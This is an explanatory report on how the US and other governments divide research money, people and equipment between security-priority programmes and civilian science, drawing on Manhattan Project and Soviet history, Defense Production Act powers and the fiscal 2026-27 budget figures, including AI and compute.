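# How governments divide money and people between security-priority and civilian research in a technology race

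## What do governments divide between security and civilian research?

Modern governments pay for two kinds of research. Security research serves the armed forces, the intelligence services and other parts of national defence. Civilian research covers everything else, from medicine and energy to basic science, including non-military work at universities and firms. In most years the two kinds share one public budget, and ministries and legislators negotiate changes to the split.

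A technology race can upset that arrangement. States are in a technology race when they expect a large advantage from getting a technology before a rival does. They often set up a security-priority programme, which is a military, intelligence or other national-security research effort that gets first claim on resources. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the standard example, and many officials now talk about artificial intelligence in similar terms. Security also influences science policy beyond any single technology. The OECD (2025), a group of mostly rich countries, found that governments increasingly fit their science policies to economic and security goals.

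### Money, people and equipment

A priority programme needs money, trained people and scarce equipment, and a government can increase the money much faster than the other two. A legislature can double a programme's budget with one vote, and if it borrows the money, it doesn't have to cut any other programme's budget.

Training researchers takes far longer. The Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, reports that the number of new science and engineering doctorates rises only about seven or eight years after research funding does. That is roughly how long a professor needs to win a federal grant, find a student and see the student through a degree. A government can shorten the wait by recruiting abroad or retraining people from neighbouring fields, but spending more will not give newcomers to reactor design twenty years' experience.

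The delay for equipment depends on the item. A laboratory can usually get another ordinary microscope within months, but producing more enriched uranium, or more of a metal that only a few refineries make, requires new plants. In AI, the scarce item is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and chip factories, data centres and power lines all take years to build.

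If a government doubles its spending on a field in one year while the number of specialists hardly changes, part of the new money raises pay for people who would have worked in the field anyway, and part draws people away from other projects. The amount of work done therefore rises much less than the budget, and some of that increase comes at the expense of those other projects. The effect is weaker when engineers are out of work and machines are idle, as in a recession.

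### How a research budget is counted

Most of the figures here are American because the US government publishes its research spending in unusual detail. *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the budget process. Agencies draft their budgets, the White House budget office revises them, and the president sends Congress a request. Congress may then pass an authorization, which sets policy and sometimes a spending level but provides no money. Congress provides the money through an appropriation, which gives an agency the legal right to commit funds (budget authority). The agency then signs contracts and awards grants (obligations) and finally pays the bills (outlays).

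A US president's budget request is only a proposal, and the amount Congress appropriates can be very different. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the president requested $27.9 billion for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which would have been a cut of about 41%. Congress appropriated $47.5 billion, a rise of 1%.

Requests can also mislead through what they include. The 2026 request for defence research assumed $37.1 billion from a separate spending law. The request was 23% higher than the year before if that money is counted, but 18% lower if it is not. The Defense Department's headline request for its whole budget also included $113.3 billion from that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

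Governments can take years to commit money appropriated for research, and they sometimes spend it on other things. *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, a bulletin from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, notes that defence research money often takes one or two years to get from appropriation to obligation. The delay can be longer at the Commerce Department, which expected its research obligations to rise from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $9.8 billion in 2025, mostly because of a law Congress had passed in 2022. The Congressional Research Service cites reporting that the administration used $8 billion of defence research funds to pay soldiers during the lapse in appropriations of autumn 2025.

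US statisticians classify research money as defence or non-defence mainly by who pays. NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) counts all research sponsored by the Defense Department as national defence, except the civil works of the Army Corps of Engineers, even when the work also serves health or space. It also counts the Energy Department's nuclear weapons research as defence. A medical study therefore counts as defence if the military funds it and as health if the NIH does. The survey behind the figures for obligations excludes the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, so part of security research is missing from the public totals.

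On this count, defence took 53% of US federal research money in fiscal 2024. In the European Union, defence received 5.8% of government research funding in 2025 (Eunews, 2026). Differences in accounting exaggerate the gap somewhat, because many European governments give universities large block grants that count as research funding and raise the civilian total, and the United States has no equivalent.

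The last division is by type of work. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, including weapons. In the official US example, studying how plant genomes change is basic research, while work to optimise the genome of one crop species is not. The boundaries blur in practice, but the White House uses them to steer agencies' research. Its *Fiscal Year 2028 R&D Priorities Memorandum* (2026) instructs agencies to report what percentage of their research portfolio falls under each type, and to name the programmes they plan to use to shift the mix.

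### Why a large defence total can contain little research

The defence appropriations act for fiscal 2026 comes to $838.7 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*. Most of that pays for soldiers, operations and weapons. About $149 billion goes to an account called research, development, test and evaluation, and this is the number that people usually mean by "defence research". NCSES breaks the account down by type of work, and for fiscal 2024, the latest year with actual figures, it looked like this:

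| Budget code and type of work | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | 2.6 | 1.8% |
| 6.2 Applied research | 7.6 | 5.1% |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | 11.3 | 7.6% |
| 6.4 Advanced components and prototypes | 39.7 | 26.8% |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | 26.2 | 17.7% |
| 6.6 Management support | 9.3 | 6.3% |
| 6.7 Upgrades to systems in service or near full production | 50.6 | 34.1% |
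| 6.8 Software pilot programmes | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| Total | 148.1 | 100% |

Basic and applied research together come to $10.2 billion, or 7% of the account. The largest single item is improving weapons that the forces already have or are about to buy in quantity. Since 2016 the official definition of development has excluded codes 6.7 and 6.8, which lowers the defence research total from $148 billion to about $97 billion. Basic and applied research make up only about a tenth of the smaller total. A chart that spans 2016 may therefore show a drop in defence research that results only from the new definition.

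The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts classified research under code 6.7 in its breakdown of the account, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that $50.6 billion goes to upgrading old systems.

Civilian agencies get most of the federal money for basic research. In fiscal 2024, defence had more than half of all federal research money but only $2.8 billion of the $44.9 billion for basic research. Health agencies had $22.7 billion of the basic research money.

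A small share of a large budget can still matter to particular fields. Universities received nearly half of the Defense Department's basic research money in fiscal 2022. The *Defense Primer* puts the department's share of federal money for university research at 46% in computer and information sciences, 58% in electrical engineering and 62% in aerospace engineering.

### Crowding out, crowding in, spillovers and dual use

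Crowding out happens when a rise in one kind of research spending causes another kind to fall, usually because both need the same people or equipment. A missile programme might hire the signal-processing engineers of a firm that makes hospital scanners, causing the firm to shelve its next scanner. Crowding in happens when a rise in public research spending causes private research spending to rise too. If a defence agency pays to show that a new battery chemistry works, a carmaker may invest its own money in it. Economists also call public and private research substitutes in the scanner case and complements in the battery case.

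A spillover is a benefit from research that reaches people or firms who did not pay for it. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), a study of US research budgets since the Second World War, cites evidence that NIH spending leads private firms to produce more patents. Dual-use technology has both military and civilian uses. Satellite navigation, for example, guides both missiles and delivery vans. Such technology moves in both directions between the military and civilian sectors. The Defense Department increasingly relies on products that firms developed for commercial markets, so a loss to civilian research today may harm the military later.

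### Growth, direction and use

Arguments about priority programmes often conflate three questions: whether the total amount of research grows, whether its direction changes, and whether civilians can use the results. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to either of the others.

Government research budgets and total national research spending can move in opposite directions, because firms carry out 73% of research and development in OECD countries. In 2024, total research spending across the OECD grew by 2.6% after inflation, while government research budgets fell by 4.1%, according to the OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026).

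In the same year, as government research budgets shrank, funding for defence research rose by 1.2% and funding for energy and environmental research fell by 8%. The mix of research can change even when total funding does not. If the US moved $1 billion from health research to defence research, and each field kept its fiscal 2024 spending proportions, basic research would lose about $450 million, because it receives roughly 48% of health research funding but less than 3% of defence research funding.

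When defence research grows and civilian research shrinks, it does not always mean that one crowded out the other. In fiscal 2024 the Defense Department's research obligations rose by 14.4% while those of the US health department fell by 7.1%. NCSES attributes the fall mainly to one agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, whose research obligations dropped from $33.9 billion in fiscal 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2024 as emergency COVID-19 money ran out. NIH obligations rose slightly in fiscal 2024. Showing crowding out requires evidence that civilian research would have been larger without the defence increase.

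Budget tables do not show whether civilians can use the results of security research. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that the military often classifies its research to stay ahead of rivals, which limits spillovers. Some results, such as ways to make submarines quieter, would have little civilian use even if they were public. Others become useful to civilians only after they are no longer secret, or after the researchers take jobs elsewhere.

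### Two opposing expectations

On one view, priority programmes harm civilian research by taking specialists and equipment from other laboratories, because the supply of both is close to fixed in the short run. Most of the programmes' money goes into building particular systems and adds little to general knowledge, and secrecy keeps much of what they do learn from other researchers. The damage may not show in the accounts, since a civilian agency can keep its whole budget and still lose its best people, or wait two years for a machine that used to arrive in six months.

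The other view is that priority programmes fund knowledge and skills that civilians later use. A state that fears losing a race will fund work too expensive or uncertain for any firm, and will buy the first crude versions of a technology at prices no ordinary customer would pay. It also trains people, many of whom eventually take their skills to universities and companies, even when they can't take the documents with them.

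Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened without the race. If the legislature would have spent the same money on medicine or energy, civilian research has clearly lost that money. If it would never have approved the spending, civilian research can lose only people and equipment, and the size of that loss depends on how scarce they were. Both views could also be right about the same programme at different times. A programme that takes many physicists from universities in its first two years might, after ten years, have trained more than it took.

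## By what powers does a government put a priority programme first?

A government can give a programme more money to bid for what it needs, order suppliers to serve it ahead of everyone else, or use several powers in between. The table lists six powers, from mildest to strongest, as they work in the United States.

| Power | Who decides | What the supplier must do | What a displaced user can do |
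|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Congress | Nothing | Lobby Congress, or outbid the programme |
| Research contract | The agency running the programme | Nothing until it signs | Offer the researchers better terms |
| Guaranteed purchase or loan | The president or a department, using money from Congress | Nothing until it signs | Buy elsewhere, or wait for new capacity |
| Priority rating | A department using the president's delegated power | Accept the order and fill it before unrated ones | Seek a rating or an exception |
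| Allocation of materials | A department using the president's delegated power | Sell in the amounts and to the users that officials choose | Apply to officials for a share |
| State ownership | The government, as owner | Follow the owner's instructions | Appeal to the owner |

### Money and contracts

An appropriation lets a programme bid for people and equipment, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply them. Congress can also use appropriations to hold a programme back. The stopgap law that funds US agencies until 11 December 2026 mostly continues the previous year's spending. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff summary, *Division A*, it also stops the Defense Department from starting new programmes or raising production rates unless the law makes an exception. Under such a law, an established programme keeps its money while a newer one, which may be more urgent, has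 to wait.

Secrecy weakens this check, because other claimants on the budget can hardly object to a programme they don't know about. During the Second World War the army paid for the atomic bomb out of general accounts, and it told a few leaders of the House of Representatives about the project only in February 1944.

With a research contract, the government also chooses the problem. The model for most later American practice is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran much of the country's wartime research. It grew out of a committee that the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to create in June 1940. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how OSRD worked, using its contract records and the accounts of people who ran it. The president's discretionary funds paid for the committee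 at first, and Congress began to fund the work after Roosevelt created OSRD in 1941. Annual spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third. In total, OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts.

Most weapons projects began in OSRD's specialist sections, where civilian scientists met officers who knew the military problem. A section drafted a plan that listed possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision, or approved an urgent request on the spot. In medical research, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and more than thirty expert committees reviewed them before Bush approved the winners.

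OSRD picked contractors for speed. In the summer of 1940, its officials surveyed universities about their staff and machines, and they preferred institutions that needed to add the least before starting. Ten states received 90% of the spending. A contract described the goal in general terms and set a due date for the final report, but it left the method to the researchers. It might last six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well. Contractors usually began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract.

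No firm had to take a contract, and several refused because OSRD's original patent terms let the government decide who would own any invention. Companies were lending their best researchers at cost, often for problems close to their own business, and they feared that the government might license the results to their competitors and not to them. After long negotiations, OSRD drew up a second clause that gave contractors the first right to patent and the government a free licence for defence uses. OSRD tried to get a licence for all government uses and failed. So even in wartime, a firm with skills the government needed could bargain over terms. OSRD kept the original clause for large university programmes such as radar, and moved the atomic contracts to that clause once a bomb looked possible.

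OSRD also ranked its projects when they competed for elite scientists or materials, and radar, fission and penicillin were among those it favoured. Gross and Sampat describe quarrels between OSRD divisions over who should run a project, and struggles with other government laboratories over staff. They also caution that much of the history comes from OSRD's leaders, who wrote it with their own policy aims.

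### Guaranteed purchases and loans

Firms may hesitate to build a factory for a product that only the military wants. A government can take on part of the risk by lending money or promising to buy the output. In a July 2025 deal, for example, the US Defense Department guaranteed the rare-earth producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and bought shares in the company.

The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It also contains the powers to rate orders and allocate materials. Title III of the act lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms that will expand the supply of goods essential to national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes the checks on this spending in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Before using purchases or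 subsidies, the president must personally determine that certain conditions hold, and officials must tell the responsible committees of Congress about the shortage they want to fix. Spending more than $50 million on one shortage ordinarily requires an act of Congress.

On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed a series of these determinations covering electricity grids, natural gas, coal, petroleum and large energy infrastructure. He justified the coal determination partly by the electricity that AI and new industry will need. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, the determinations waive some of the usual prerequisites for Title III support. The commentary does not describe them as waiving the permits and environmental reviews that individual projects may need.

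The money comes from $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025, with almost no instructions in the statute about how to use it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists what the Energy Department has announced:

- up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants
- up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California
- up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia
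- $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York

That is as much as $592 million, and the administration has also promised an unstated amount of support to a Texas oil refinery. Roll Call reports that officials made several of the announcements beside Republican candidates in contested races, a few weeks before the midterm elections. Coal plants and pipelines matter to military bases, but they also matter to nearly everyone else, and a president could use the same reasoning to call almost any large industry essential to defence.

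Title III can eventually help civilian buyers, since a new transformer factory will sell to them too. In the meantime, the subsidised projects need already scarce transformers and construction crews, so other buyers may wait longer. Those buyers' remedies are mostly political or local. State officials in New York have long opposed the gas pipeline, and the determination gives the project money without settling that dispute.

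The act also has a milder tool, which lets competing firms plan together under government supervision. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to speed up munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

### Priority ratings in the Second World War

A priority rating is a legal mark on a government order that requires the supplier to fill that order before others. The Manhattan Project needed many of these ratings. In June 1944, near its peak, it employed about 129,000 people, most of them construction workers, according to Vincent Jones's official army history, *Manhattan* (1985). By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, roughly three and a half times OSRD's total spending.

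Even so, the bomb project did not have top priority at first. Major American war orders in 1942 carried ratings from AA-1 down to AA-4, and officials kept a AAA rating for emergencies. The army's supply staff rated the project AA-3, the same as an explosives plant in Pennsylvania, because they reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for essential weapons and equipment.

General Leslie Groves took over the project that September and almost at once asked Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, for authority to issue AAA ratings himself. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves recalls that Nelson refused, then gave in when Groves threatened to tell the president that the project should be abandoned because the board would not cooperate. Nelson's signed letter survives, but the story of the threat depends on Groves's account. Groves had to promise to use AAA only when necessary. Routine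 orders stayed at AA-3, which was often too low, and he did not get AA-1 for them until July 1944.

Ratings could only change the order in which suppliers did their work, so each urgent programme delayed another. Richard Leighton and Robert Coakley describe a clear case in *Global Logistics and Strategy* (1955), another official army history. In 1942 the navy gave landing craft top priority for a possible invasion of Europe. Destroyer escorts, small warships that protected convoys from submarines, needed the same shipyards, engines and steel, so they had to wait. When the invasion became less imminent and losses to submarines mounted, the navy reversed the order, and commanders later found themselves short of landing craft.

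It is harder to find a weapons programme that waited specifically because of the Manhattan Project, partly because so few people knew what the project's orders were for. Its effect on civilian science is easier to see in particular cases. In 1943 the project took Harvard's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to its laboratory at Los Alamos with Harvard's agreement. Harvard's physicists did not have a new one running until 1949.

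### How a rating works today

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president the power to rate orders, and the president has delegated it to several departments. Commerce handles most industrial goods, and it lets the Defense Department and other agencies rate their own orders. Of the two ratings, DO puts an order before any unrated order, and DX puts it before both DO and unrated orders. DX is for a small number of programmes that the defence secretary or deputy secretary has approved.

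The steps are in a guide for suppliers, the Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025), and in the regulation itself:

1. The buyer sends an order with a rating, a specific delivery date, an authorised signature and a statement that the order is for national defence. If any of these is missing, the order is not a rated order.
2. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can refuse if, for instance, it does not sell the item or the buyer will not meet its normal terms. It cannot refuse because it has already promised the goods to an unrated customer.
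3. If it cannot meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet.
4. It reschedules other work where necessary, even if that means diverting goods that are ready to ship to someone else.
5. It puts the same rating on its own orders for parts, and its suppliers do likewise, all the way down the supply chain. Small orders, below a threshold of at least $125,000, can go without a rating if the parts will arrive on time anyway.

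Suppose a firm makes ten vacuum pumps a month, and a university has ordered ten for the end of June. A radar contractor then sends a DO order for six pumps, due the same day. The contractor gets its six in June, and the university gets four in June and six in July. If a missile programme then sends a DX order for eight, also due at the end of June, it gets all eight on time. The radar contractor now gets two in June and four in July. The university gets none in June, six in July and the last four in August.

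The firm may not charge the missile programme more than it would charge an ordinary customer for a comparable order, so the programme gets ahead without outbidding anyone. The university bears the cost of the delay and probably cannot recover it from the firm, because a supplier that follows the regulation has legal protection against claims. The university's best hope is to get a rating too, by showing that its own research supports an approved defence programme. If two rated orders conflict, the supplier can ask the government for help, and so can a rated customer who objects to the new schedule.

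A buyer cannot use a rating to get goods earlier or in larger amounts than needed. Ratings do not apply to contracts of employment, so the government cannot use one to move a scientist from one laboratory to another. A supplier also needs special permission to use a rating for machinery that would expand its plant. Ratings therefore mostly divide up what existing factories can make, and a government that wants more factories has to turn to Title III.

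### Has anyone rated AI chips?

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a priority rating aimed at AI chips or computing time. That is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because rated orders are contracts between buyers and suppliers, and the government does not publish a list of them. Ordinary chips do get ratings through the supply chain. In an example from the regulation, a firm with a rated order for a navigation system must use the same rating when it buys the semiconductors.

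In 2023 President Biden used the act in another way, to require AI developers to share safety test results. Trump later repealed that order. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) also reports that defence officials threatened in February 2026 to invoke the act against the AI developer Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models.

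Title I covers services as well as goods, so officials could probably try to put a priority rating on data-centre time. A rating on chips would have limited reach, because the regulation has no force outside the United States and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips for AI. An American chip designer might have to give the government the first chips it receives, but a rating could not make the Taiwanese factory produce them sooner.

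### Allocation

Ratings lose their value when officials hand out too many. In 1941 and 1942, United States agencies issued so many high ratings that a factory could hold one and still not get its steel. The War Production Board responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in 1943. Every three months the board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the army, the navy, the agency that built merchant ships and other claimants. Each claimant then divided its share among its contractors. An office argued for civilian users, but it had to compete with the armed services in wartime.

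A programme with top priority could still face shortages. The Manhattan Project needed huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, but copper was too scarce for the coils. The project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

The president can still allocate materials under Title I, but the law sets a higher bar for controlling a material's general distribution to civilian buyers. Officials must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs would otherwise disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Officials have separate powers over energy, which let them require priority or allocation to maximise domestic supplies. The Energy Department was long the only department to hold these energy powers, but in September 2026 Trump extended them to the Interior Department, which manages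 federal land and its oil, gas and coal. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule scheduled for publication on 4 December, sets out how the department will use them.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has recently done so for only a few months at a time. In November 2025 it extended the act until the end of January 2026, and it then extended it until the end of September (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The stopgap law of September 2026 renewed the act again. A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December.

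A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and change both main powers. The bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under Title III, spending more than $50 million on a shortage would no longer require an act of Congress. If the bill passes, a future administration would find it harder to commandeer supplies for a priority technology programme but easier to pay for new supplies.

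### State ownership

A government that owns a factory can decide what it makes without using a priority rating. The US government owned the Manhattan Project's main plants and hired companies to run them. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. In 1946 Congress went further and made the government the owner of all fissionable material in the country, so a private laboratory that wanted some for research had to ask the government for it.

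Buying a minority of a company's shares, as the Defense Department did with MP Materials, gives much less control. The department can influence the firm as a shareholder but still needs a contract or a priority rating to claim its output. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel has proposed limits on such investments and a board to oversee them.

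The Soviet state owned nearly all industry and allocated materials centrally. In August 1945 Stalin put the atomic bomb under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), describes how the committee drew labour and materials from across a ruined economy. From 1957 a permanent Military-Industrial Commission coordinated weapons work, and its decisions bound both civilian and defence ministries. Emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry said that military customers took the best materials and components from civilian plants. Military inspectors in the factories could reject anything below standard, and civilian customers often got the rejects.

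Historians disagree about how complete this control was. In *Guns and Rubles* (2008), Mark Harrison and colleagues found from Stalin-era archives that arms factories had considerable power over the military. Managers turned down orders, padded their costs and delivered late, and the army put up with much of it because it had few other suppliers. This evidence predates the commission, and many later records are still closed. The border between military and civilian industry was also less clear than the émigré accounts suggest. In *The Soviet Defence Industry* (1991), Julian Cooper showed that defence ministries made many of the country's consumer goods, including nearly all its televisions.

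A Soviet civilian plant that lost its materials could not buy more, because there was no open market. Its managers could complain to their ministry, but they also hoarded what they could and employed fixers, known as *tolkachi*, to get supplies through favours and barter. The hoarding worsened shortages at other plants.

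## How is public research money split in 2026?

The United States has no final research budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. Its agencies are running on a stopgap law, at roughly 2026 levels, until 11 December. President Trump sent Congress a budget request in April. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Senate Republicans have published drafts of all twelve, but Akin expects the drafts to be used in negotiations and almost certainly never to reach the Senate floor. Only the first column of figures below is law.

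| Account ($ billion) | 2026, enacted | 2027, president's request | 2027, latest from Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence research, development, test and evaluation | about 149 | more than 203 | Senate draft 203 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 47.5 | 41.4 (−13%) | Senate draft 49 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 8.75 | 3.96 (−55%) | House committee 7.0; Senate draft 8.83 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8.4 | 7.14 (−15%) | House bill 8.53 |
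| NASA science | 7.25 | 3.9 (−46%) | House committee 6.0; Senate draft 7.43 |

The Senate's defence figure is from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft bill. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that the committee cut the research accounts to pay for other items, such as munitions. Since $203 billion is far above the 2026 level, the cut must be from a larger request by the president.

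The NSF, which funds research in most fields outside medicine, would lose the largest share of its money. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, compares the House and Senate figures for the NSF. The cut in the president's request looks smaller if one includes money that the president wants Congress to provide through a separate law, which brings the request to $5.1 billion. But that total includes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request*.

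The Senate's NIH figure comes from the office of the responsible subcommittee's chair, as reported by the local radio station WWNR in *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. The figure may include funds that the $47.5 billion for 2026 leaves out, which would make the increase smaller than it looks.

Published figures for the Energy Department's science office also disagree a little. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* gives $8.4 billion for 2026, $160 million more than in 2025. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* gives $8.25 billion, almost exactly the 2025 level. Some commentators therefore report the cut proposed for 2027 as 13.5%, measured from the lower figure, and others as 15%, measured from the higher one.

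The four civilian accounts together have $71.9 billion in 2026. The president asked for $56.4 billion, which is $15.5 billion, or 22%, less. Under that request, the NIH would lose the most in dollars, about $6 billion.

### How much of the defence increase is likely to happen

The request would raise all defence spending by $445 billion, or 42%, and cut non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10%, according to Agarwal's *White House Once Again Proposes Massive Cuts to Scientific Research and Education*, for the Association of American Universities. The cuts to science are mainly a separate decision from the defence increase. All the non-defence cuts together would cover only about a sixth of that increase, and the cuts to the four research accounts would cover 3.5% of it, so the administration could have left civilian science alone and still requested almost as large an increase for defence.

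The 42% increase also depends on $350 billion that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. Without that money, the increase over the same base would be about $95 billion, or 9%. In September, *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, rated the chances of another reconciliation bill in this Congress as very low. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the chances after that look no better.

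Republican appropriators also dislike funding defence through reconciliation. They complain in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous year's reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. Stopgap laws also do not extend such money. The appropriators argue that one-time sums give firms little reason to invest in their own research and factories. Their draft therefore moves nearly $69 billion of the president's reconciliation requests into the ordinary defence bill. The bill's total, $1.07 trillion, stays within $30 million of the request, so other items had to shrink.

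The same accounting problem affects defence research. The Senate's $203 billion is 36% more than the 2026 figure of $149 billion. If the 2026 figure also includes the $37.1 billion that the Pentagon expected for research from the 2025 reconciliation law, the rise is only 9%. The smaller rise is probably the fairer comparison, because the Senate's number covers some work that the administration wanted to fund through reconciliation.

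### The cut to the Pentagon's own basic research

The administration asked for far more defence money but proposed cutting the basic and applied research that might lead to later weapons. According to the University of Washington, defence basic research would fall by $207 million to $2.14 billion, and applied research by $1.07 billion to $6.09 billion. Adding the cuts back gives 2026 levels of $2.35 billion and $7.16 billion, so the reductions are 9% and 15%.

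Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) also reports a 9% cut to defence basic research. But CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, says the request would cut $3 billion from basic defence research and $1 billion from applied. The applied figure fits the budget tables, but the basic figure can't be right because the Pentagon's whole basic research budget for 2026 is less than $3 billion. The mistake may have arisen because CSIS was working from the short outline that the White House published before the Pentagon's detailed tables came out.

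The cuts would fall unevenly. The army would lose 25% of its basic research money and 40% of its applied research money. The air force would lose 5% and 21% respectively, and the navy's basic research money would fall by 12%. Department-wide programmes, including those of the research agency DARPA, would get 2% more for basic research but 10% less for applied research.

If Congress adopted the Senate's $203 billion total for the Pentagon's research account and the president's figures for basic and applied research, those two categories would make up 4% of the account, down from 7% in fiscal 2024. Most of the growth would go into building, testing and upgrading particular systems.

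University engineers and computer scientists could lose funding from both the Pentagon and the NSF, two large funders of their fields. A department that lost an army grant would find it harder to replace it with an NSF grant, because the NSF would have less than half its former budget.

### Where the AI money goes

The White House lists AI among its top research priorities, yet the NSF's AI research would shrink. Agarwal reports substantial cuts to the agency's programmes in AI, quantum technology and advanced manufacturing, all areas the administration says it favours. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) describes AI as an agency-wide investment, funded through several directorates that each cover a group of fields. The University of Washington found that every directorate in the main research account would lose money, and that the social, behavioural and economic sciences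 directorate would close. The main account would fall by $4.7 billion, to $3.4 billion.

Within this smaller budget, the NSF plans to concentrate on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission. AI could therefore get a larger share of the agency's money but fewer dollars than before. Other fields, from ecology to sociology, would lose money both from the overall cut and from the shift toward these priorities.

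Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order tells the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers, scientific data and AI models of its national laboratories, so that researchers can use AI to form and test hypotheses much faster. The mission is hard to classify as either security or civilian research because its aims include energy and basic discovery as well as national security, and the department's laboratories include the ones that design nuclear weapons.

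The Energy Department's budget request shows a similar shift towards AI. According to the House Science Committee, it would move $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to a new Office of AIQ, for AI and quantum work. The Office of Science's total cut is between $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion, depending on the base. On paper, then, nearly all the money would stay in research, but physicists who work on neither AI nor quantum technology would still lose out. The House refused the change, and its bill gives the Office of AIQ nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion.

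The same department runs the nuclear weapons programme through its National Nuclear Security Administration, which also handles naval reactors and work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) reports that the request would add $7.4 billion, or 29%, to the agency's $25.4 billion budget. The increase alone is larger than the entire request for the Office of Science, but much of the agency's money goes to production and maintenance, and only part of it counts as research.

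The largest sums for AI are in the Pentagon's request. It would raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones and other autonomous weapons, from $225 million in 2026 to about $55 billion. That is roughly as much as the president requested for the NIH, the NSF, the Energy Department's science office and NASA science combined. Much of the money would buy drones, so the group's budget is not a research budget like the NSF's.

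Nearly all of this increase appears to depend on reconciliation. *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, from the trade news site MeriTalk, lists $53.6 billion for drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in the reconciliation request. The Senate draft instead provides an extra $3 billion in ordinary funds for the group, which it calls the Defense Autonomous Working Group, and spreads that money across the services. This would still be more than thirteen times the group's 2026 budget, and it is a much better guide to what the group may get in 2027.

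### A race within NASA's budget

Civilian agencies can have priority programmes too. NASA is trying to return astronauts to the Moon before China lands its own there, and its science programmes compete with that effort for money. The president's request would cut NASA's total budget by 23% and would also cut its science budget. The House committee's bill would keep the total at about $24.4 billion, the same as in 2026, but cut science to $6 billion (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The rest of the agency would gain roughly $1.2 billion.

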